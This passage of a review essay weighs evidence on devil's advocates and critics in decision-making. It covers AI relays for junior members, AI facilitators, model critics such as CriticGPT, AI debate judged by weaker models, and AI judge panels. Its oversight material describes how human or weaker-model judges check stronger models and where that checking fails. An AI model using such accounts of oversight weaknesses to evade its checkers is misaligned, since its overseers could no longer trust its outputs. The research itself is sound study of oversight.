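The 2026 experiment tested this system. All 24 groups did one task without AI. For the other task, half the groups had an AI that posted only its own counterarguments, and the other half had one that also relayed the junior's messages. The seniors did not know about the relay. The table shows the juniors' averages. All rows except the last use seven-point scales.

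| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay seems to have harmed the people it was supposed to protect. They felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied, and felt they had less influence and less support from their teammates, while seniors' ratings barely changed. They also typed more, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

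The AI's own counterarguments look slightly harmful to psychological safety in the first row, probably only because of who was in which group. The 2025 paper reports exactly the same average and spread for its 12 juniors with the AI, so they are probably the same people as in that row. Without the AI, those juniors had averaged only 3.67. If so, the juniors who used the relay had averaged about 4.83 without it, and their scores fell even more than the table suggests. The overlap also means that the larger experiment does not independently confirm the smaller one's findings about counterarguments.

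Interviews help explain why the relay failed. When a relayed message got no response, the junior who had sent it was being ignored without anyone else knowing. One junior had expected the AI's backing to win their opinion more recognition, and felt intimidated when it did not. Seniors who ignored an automatic counterargument were not snubbing anyone in the group. Juniors also disliked waiting for the AI's turn, and one complained that the AI made their idea sound too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

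The relay also loses the main information that sincere dissent gives a group, which is that a colleague has doubts. If the AI posts an objection every eight messages whatever the junior thinks, its objections are no evidence that the junior disagrees. Better engineering couldn't fix this, because it is how the system keeps the junior anonymous. There was only one junior, so if the seniors could tell from the AI's messages that someone disagreed, they would know who it was. An anonymous channel for a department of fifty could reveal that somebody disagreed without revealing who.

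A group can still receive the content of a relayed message, even though it cannot tell whether the sender is sincere. But the juniors differed from the seniors mainly in their goals, so they had few facts to pass on. A member with private knowledge might get more from the system, though the group still could not question the source. In the pump firm, the sales director could use the relay to report the rumour that a competitor had leased a site nearby. The other directors could not ask who had heard it or from whom, and they might well assume that the AI was speculating or had made it up.

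Only 12 juniors used the relay, and the experimenters had induced their opinions by telling them to be bold. Someone with a strong conviction or a real fear of dismissal might welcome a channel that these participants disliked. Lee and colleagues accept that the relay could still be useful where open dissent is severely punished. They also suggest letting people approve the wording and choose when the message appears. These changes would address some of the complaints but not the loss of evidence.

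### Facilitation with and without a critic

An AI might help a group as much by keeping order and taking notes as by acting as a critic. Alsobay and colleagues tested an AI facilitator in groups that had to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling their facts. Each member's own facts favoured the same wrong city, Myloria. Every 90 seconds, the AI posted a message that encouraged members to contribute or summarised the pros and cons so far.

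Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, an effect size of 0.61. All five members contributed at least one fact in 61 per cent of the groups with the AI, compared with 39 per cent of the others. But 23 per cent of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

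The researchers worked out which city each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members had mentioned. This method would have picked the best city in 63 per cent of the groups with the AI and 60 per cent of those without it. Most groups of both kinds had therefore heard enough to get the answer right, but many chose another city anyway. Facts about Myloria counted for almost twice as much in their choices as facts about the best city. Better sharing of facts does not solve that problem, but someone who argued against Myloria might have helped.

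People are also poor judges of what a facilitator has done for them. For *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, published by Google DeepMind in June 2026, Parisi, Thain and colleagues had 879 people, in groups of three, discuss how to divide a real $7,200 among charities. They first compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. They then used Gemini to compare two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. In one style the facilitator summarised the discussion, and in the other it looked for problems such as low engagement or hasty agreement.

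The AI did not significantly increase agreement in either study. Participants still preferred having it, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The AI also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where these shifts happened.

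An AI critic could steer a group in the same way, by choosing which option to attack, and the group might be happy with it. Lee and colleagues' results can't rule this out, because the main benefit they found was satisfaction. Their tasks had no right answer, so the results also can't show whether the AI's counterarguments led to better choices.

The best evidence on whether groups reach correct decisions comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. Each of three candidates had ten ratings, and the right choice was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all members saw the same four ratings, and each member also saw two that the others did not.

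The facilitator, which used GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate by challenging an emerging consensus. Whenever someone posted a message, one call to the model scored each intervention from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, a second call wrote the message. In some groups everyone saw the facilitator's messages, while in others it wrote to each member privately.

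Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) agreed unanimously on the right candidate. With the shared facilitator, 26 of 46 did (57 per cent), and the rate was the same with the private one. The improvement was large, even though the facilitator had none of the candidates' ratings in advance.

Some of the improvement may have been in agreement rather than accuracy. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. The AI may have turned some two-to-one votes for the right candidate into unanimous ones, which would help a committee that needs everyone's support.

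The facilitator's instructions also gave it an advantage that few real facilitators have. The shared version listed which member had information about teaching, which about funding and so on. A chair may know that the finance director understands the costs, but seldom knows who has each missing fact.

The devil's advocate may not explain why this result differs from Alsobay's, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and better-timed messages. Their group members also started with three different favourites, one of them correct, while everyone in Alsobay's groups had reason to prefer the same wrong city. In the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups did far better when one member preferred the right candidate from the start. Córdova's groups already had such a member, who could have been a sincere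 dissenter, and the AI may have helped mainly by keeping the discussion going until that person shared their facts.

The critic was instructed to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for the rival, in fewer than 75 words. Arguing for a rival goes beyond devil's advocacy towards dialectical inquiry. It suits a hidden-profile task because it directs attention to candidates whose strengths nobody has yet mentioned.

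The devil's advocate message reached 76 per cent of participants with the shared facilitator and 56 per cent with the private one, while nearly everyone received a summary. Comparing groups that received the message with groups that did not would be misleading, because the AI sent it when people seemed to be agreeing too soon. Those groups were probably doing worse to begin with, so even a helpful message could look harmful. Running the same facilitator with the devil's advocate switched off in a random half of the groups would show what it contributed.

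## Studies of critics assigned to check machine answers and arguments

People usually consult an AI on their own. They ask a question, get one answer and decide whether to trust it. AI researchers call this arrangement consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, and it resembles the expert approach. Having a person or a second model criticise the answer resembles devil's advocacy. Having two models argue for opposite answers, which AI researchers call debate, resembles dialectical inquiry.

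### Where the resemblance fails

AI debate is designed differently from Mason's procedure. Dialectical inquiry reverses a plan's assumptions, whereas AI debaters usually defend opposite answers, which can rest on the same mistaken assumption. For example, two models could argue over whether the pump firm should build its factory in the north or the south without either mentioning the rival. The judge of an AI debate picks one of two fixed answers, while a dialectical group writes a new plan from the assumptions it still accepts after the debate.

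In experiments on consultancy, researchers have often told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that judges then do worse than under debate. In ordinary use, few advisers are wrong that often, or deliberately wrong, so these experiments may exaggerate how much it helps to have someone challenge the adviser.

Human advisers and critics also have reputations to protect. A planner whose factories stand idle loses influence, and so does a colleague who objects to everything. A model has no reputation to lose, so nothing discourages it from presenting a weak objection as confidently as a strong one. A firm could partly make up for this by recording how often the model's past objections were right.

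Two copies of one model probably share most of their blind spots, more than two people from the same business school would. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and expected it to detect the same mistakes in both roles. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small study in which an AI raised no concerns about its own critique of a research paper but several about critiques by people. The human critiques may have been worse, but a critic that shared the writer's errors would produce the same pattern.

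A model can catch some of its own mistakes, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that models which could solve 60 to 74 per cent of a set of problems correctly judged 76 to 91 per cent of proposed answers. Some of that accuracy takes no skill, since a checker that called every answer correct would score about as well as the solver, but the rest reflects skill at checking.

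A language model can produce a plausible objection to almost anything. Saunders and colleagues made their model criticise even perfect summaries. People can do this too, but a model can write twenty more objections in a minute. A reader who has to assess them all may give up and judge them by how confident they sound.

### Critics that help people find faults

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list all the faults they could find in a summary of part of a long text. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. A person had planted a fault in some of the summaries. People with the model's help found the planted fault 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those working alone.

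The people who had planted the faults judged 71 per cent of the criticisms valid when the critics had help from the model, and 73 per cent when they did not. Critics with help made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. They made 0.96 valid ones per summary instead of 0.62, which implies about 0.39 invalid ones instead of 0.23.

People with help also gave the model's ordinary summaries lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The lower ratings are an improvement only if the summaries deserved them. Saunders and colleagues recognised that people might sometimes accept a wrong criticism, so they planted faults and had the people who wrote them check the results.

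Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied critics of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a critic called CriticGPT from GPT-4, a model that is now long outdated. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so they knew what there was to find. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

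CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial criticisms than the contractors. People working with CriticGPT wrote fuller reviews than people alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone, largely because they could delete its bad comments. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic which makes more claims catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones. They built a search method to control how many claims the critic made, but did not know which balance would produce the best judgements. People's reviews likewise caught fewer bugs than CriticGPT's mainly because they contained fewer comments.

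CriticGPT also checked answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it found a problem in one, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed answers called flawless without a critique, only 6 per cent got a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT probably did find real faults, but the comparison exaggerates its effect on the reviewers, because those with critiques saw only answers it had flagged, while the others saw answers called flawless in general. Some reviewers may also have accepted a mistaken critique.

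*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a later and much larger trial of AI critics, in which an AI system reviewed papers submitted to the AAAI-26 conference. When researchers planted errors in published papers, the system caught significantly more of them than the underlying model did without the system's extra steps and tools. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But people's satisfaction with advice is weak evidence that it improved their decisions, as Cosier's early experiments showed.

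The AI reviews misread some equations and tables, ran longer than readers wanted and were poor at judging which problems mattered most. Poor judgment of importance may be the most serious weakness for someone deciding whether to accept an argument. If a critic of the pump firm's plan lists fifteen objections and puts the missing rival eleventh, after the price of steel, the directors may never reach it.

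People who read the same AI critique may also come to agree more with one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* describes a study in which four people read one AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original human reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average hardly changed, but the ratings were much closer together. With only four people this may be chance, though the researchers worry that the critique anchored the ratings. If it did, a critic meant to introduce dissent could suppress the sincere dissent that helped groups in the experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues.

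### Whether a critic improves the final verdict

Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts directly, using programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed an answer. A separate run of the same model then acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer and giving reasons. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

For three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. The judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and were not noticeably more likely to reject right ones. On the programming problems, a second model arguing for its own answer could not replace the critic, and the added advocacy gave the judge nothing new to check.

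The critic did not help in the other two pairs. Its verdicts were no more accurate than the judge's, and the judge often stopped checking the problem itself once it had a critique to read. In one pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 67 per cent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in at most 31 per cent when it had one. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks its claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, but it may explain why a critic can fail to help even when it finds real faults.

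Two-sided debate has not clearly beaten a single critic. When Elasky and colleagues let the two models rebut each other, the judge did about as well as when it saw only the answer and one critique. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defending opposite claims about little-known technologies. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people who questioned a single advocate. This compares debate with an advocate rather than a critic, so it can't show that debate is better than criticism. Debate's advantage over the advocate is also uncertain, because the final gap of about 9 points has a margin of error of about 15, and the debate's readers started below the 50 per cent expected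 from guessing, so some of their improvement may only reflect an unlucky start.

### People assigned to challenge an AI

In the OpenAI experiments, people who criticised machine output without assistance did not do very well. In 2022 they missed almost three-quarters of the planted faults, although finding faults was their only task. Assigning someone to criticise an AI's answer is therefore a weak safeguard if the person lacks the time, knowledge or tools to do it.

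*ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for finding problems in AI-generated explanations and in the automatic measures of their quality. In a short controlled study, participants found more problematic examples with it than with a simpler tool. Both groups had the job of finding faults, so the study did not test whether appointing a critic helps.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes people who criticise AI-written video captions. Their criticism must be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one, because the model uses it to write the final caption. A vague complaint would not improve the caption, so the critics have an immediate reason to be specific, whereas a director who criticises a strategy may wait years to find out whether the criticism was useful.

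These studies do not compare people assigned to object with people who simply use the answer. Chiang and colleagues made that kind of comparison for groups, but their critic was an AI. To test human critics, a researcher could give everyone the same AI answers, ask half of them to write the best objection they can before deciding, and count how many wrong answers each half accepts. The experiment could also show whether having to object leads people to reject good answers.

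### Dissent among AI agents

Carro and colleagues also used panels of AI judges, which gives some idea of what happens to a model that dissents from other models. They instructed some judges in each panel to hold a true general belief about a topic and others to hold a false one. The judges read a debate, gave an answer and then discussed it with each other. Their dissent was somewhere between assigned and sincere, because they were told what to believe but not whom to oppose.

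In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Dissenters who were right also changed their answers more often than those who were wrong. This looks rather like the early agreement that worried Janis, although a wish to please colleagues would not explain it in models.

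Panels of different models did better. In panels of seven, mistaken dissenters switched to the majority's answer 28 per cent of the time and correct ones only 11 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Differences between the models may not fully explain this, because the researchers also gave these judges different demographic personas. The mixed panels also started with higher accuracy.

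A model firmly instructed to disagree would at least not give in. But it would resist a correct majority as much as a mistaken one, so its persistence would not be evidence of which side was right. In another experiment by Carro and colleagues, a person discussed each question with two models, each assigned to defend one of the two answers. People's accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent during the discussion, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

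### A critic of a hundred arguments

In a hypothetical example, an AI produces 100 arguments, 30 of them flawed. A critic that is free to find no fault exposes 18 of the flawed arguments and raises a convincing but mistaken objection to 14 of the 70 sound ones. A reader who rejects all 32 arguments the critic objects to is right about 18 of them, or 56 per cent. The reader also accepts the 12 flawed arguments that the critic missed.

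If the critic is instead told to object every time, it looks harder for faults. It convincingly exposes 21 flawed arguments, but it also makes a convincing case against 28 sound ones. Its objections to the other 51 are too weak to persuade anyone. The table compares the results with each of these two critics, with no critic, and with a reader who investigates the free critic's objections before acting on them. Of the arguments that the free critic challenged, this reader clears half of the 14 sound ones but also wrongly clears 2 of the 18 flawed ones.

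| What the reader does | Arguments rejected | Rejections that are right | Flawed arguments accepted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | – | 30 | 70 |
| Follows the critic told to object | 49 | 43% | 9 | 63 |
| Follows the critic free to find no fault | 32 | 56% | 12 | 74 |
| Investigates the free critic's objections | 23 | 70% | 14 | 79 |

The critic told to object catches the most flaws, but readers reach fewer correct verdicts with it than with no critic. A reader who cares only about not accepting flawed arguments might still prefer it, for example when approving a safety argument for a dangerous machine. The free critic, unlike one that always objects, also gives the reader useful information when it raises no objection, because only 12 of the 68 arguments it lets pass (18 per cent) are flawed.

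Even the free critic helps only if more than a quarter of the arguments are flawed, assuming that its error rates stay the same and that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If just 10 of the 100 arguments were flawed, the critic would expose 6 of them and mislead the reader about 18 sound ones. The reader would reach 78 correct verdicts, compared with 90 from accepting everything.

A second critic helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. A reader who rejected only the arguments both critics objected to would reject about 11 flawed arguments and 3 sound ones on average, so 79 per cent of those rejections would be correct. If the critics were copies that always made the same mistakes, the figure would still be only 56 per cent. With real copies, it would probably fall in between.

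The two OpenAI papers and the work by Elasky and colleagues fit the example, but none of them tests both instructions on the same critic. The 2022 model had to criticise everything, but it also scored whether an answer deserved criticism, and a user could check that score before asking for a critique. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that make more claims report more real bugs and more invented ones, which suggests that pressure to object would increase both. The critic in the 2026 experiments was free to agree, and it mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers rather than inventing objections. A critic that is free to agree may therefore be too lenient, although this one still helped three of the five judges.

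### Arguments without a checkable answer

The results on code may not carry over to business strategies or research plans, because nobody can test those before adopting them the way a programmer can run code to check an alleged bug. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied one such case by asking whether AI models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

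Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60 per cent of the pairs, slightly above chance. With less computing effort, it agreed on 48 per cent.

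Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question behind them, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right about 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, which implies that it was usually wrong about the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same prompt.

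Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks.

Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so agreeing with the researchers does not prove a judgement right. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If the commenter is right, the gap between 60 and 77 per cent may partly reflect first impressions that the researchers shared.

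The discussions between researchers are also a small test of sincere dissent. Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with keeping only strongly confident judgements, raised agreement with other researchers from 53 to 68 per cent. Discussion alone did not raise agreement across all judgements, which went from 53 to 49 per cent. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but there were so few of these that the rise could be chance. Discussion did reveal some plain errors, such as one researcher's misreading of a proposal.

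*TASTE* tests ranking, which is a different skill from criticism. A model might identify a missing control group but be unable to judge whether that flaw makes the proposal worse than another. The AI conference reviews similarly identified many problems but judged their importance badly. So an AI critic may still be useful for open-ended arguments if a knowledgeable person decides how much each objection matters. An expert who left that decision to the model would be relying on the weaker judge, and Elasky and colleagues' critics did not help in that situation.

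### Tested design choices and analogies

Research on management and dissent suggests several ways to set up a critic of machine arguments. Experiments on AI support some of these, though they often support a slightly different claim.

| Design choice | What experiments on AI support | What is still an analogy |
|---|---|---|
| An independent critic | Mixed panels resisted mistaken majorities better than copies of one model (Carro and colleagues) | A critic from a different developer finds more faults than a second copy of the same model |
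| Specific objections | Critics helped only the judges that kept checking their claims (Elasky and colleagues) | A specific objection works better than a vague one about the same fault |
| A required reply | Rebuttals between the two models added nothing measurable (Elasky and colleagues) | Decision makers choose better if they must answer each objection |
| A stated alternative | A critic helped without offering its own answer (Elasky and colleagues) | An alternative helps people choose between open-ended plans |

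In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic was useful even though it was the same model as the proposer. Someone with access to only one AI can therefore still benefit from asking for a check in a fresh conversation, at least on problems like those in the experiments. The case for an independent critic is still strong in theory, as the example with two critics shows.

Specific objections give a judge something to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. McAleese and colleagues made CriticGPT's objections specific by attaching each comment to a quotation from the answer. Valacich and Schwenk found that objective criticism led to better decisions than carping criticism, which also suggests that specific objections help, but the carping criticism differed in tone as well.

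The Church had to answer the Promoter of the Faith, which kept it from ignoring his objections. Rebuttals had a different purpose in the study by Elasky and colleagues, where the proposer defended its answer to a judge that could work through the problem itself, so the result on rebuttals may not count against requiring a reply. A rule like the Church's could stop readers from ignoring a long AI critique, though they might write token answers to get past it.

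Naming an alternative probably matters less when a critic is checking whether an answer is correct than when a group is choosing a plan. A reader can reject a faulty program without having a better one, but a board that rejects a proposed factory still has to decide what to do about demand. A critic who names another option makes the plan easier to give up. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator named a rival candidate, but they did not compare this with criticism alone.
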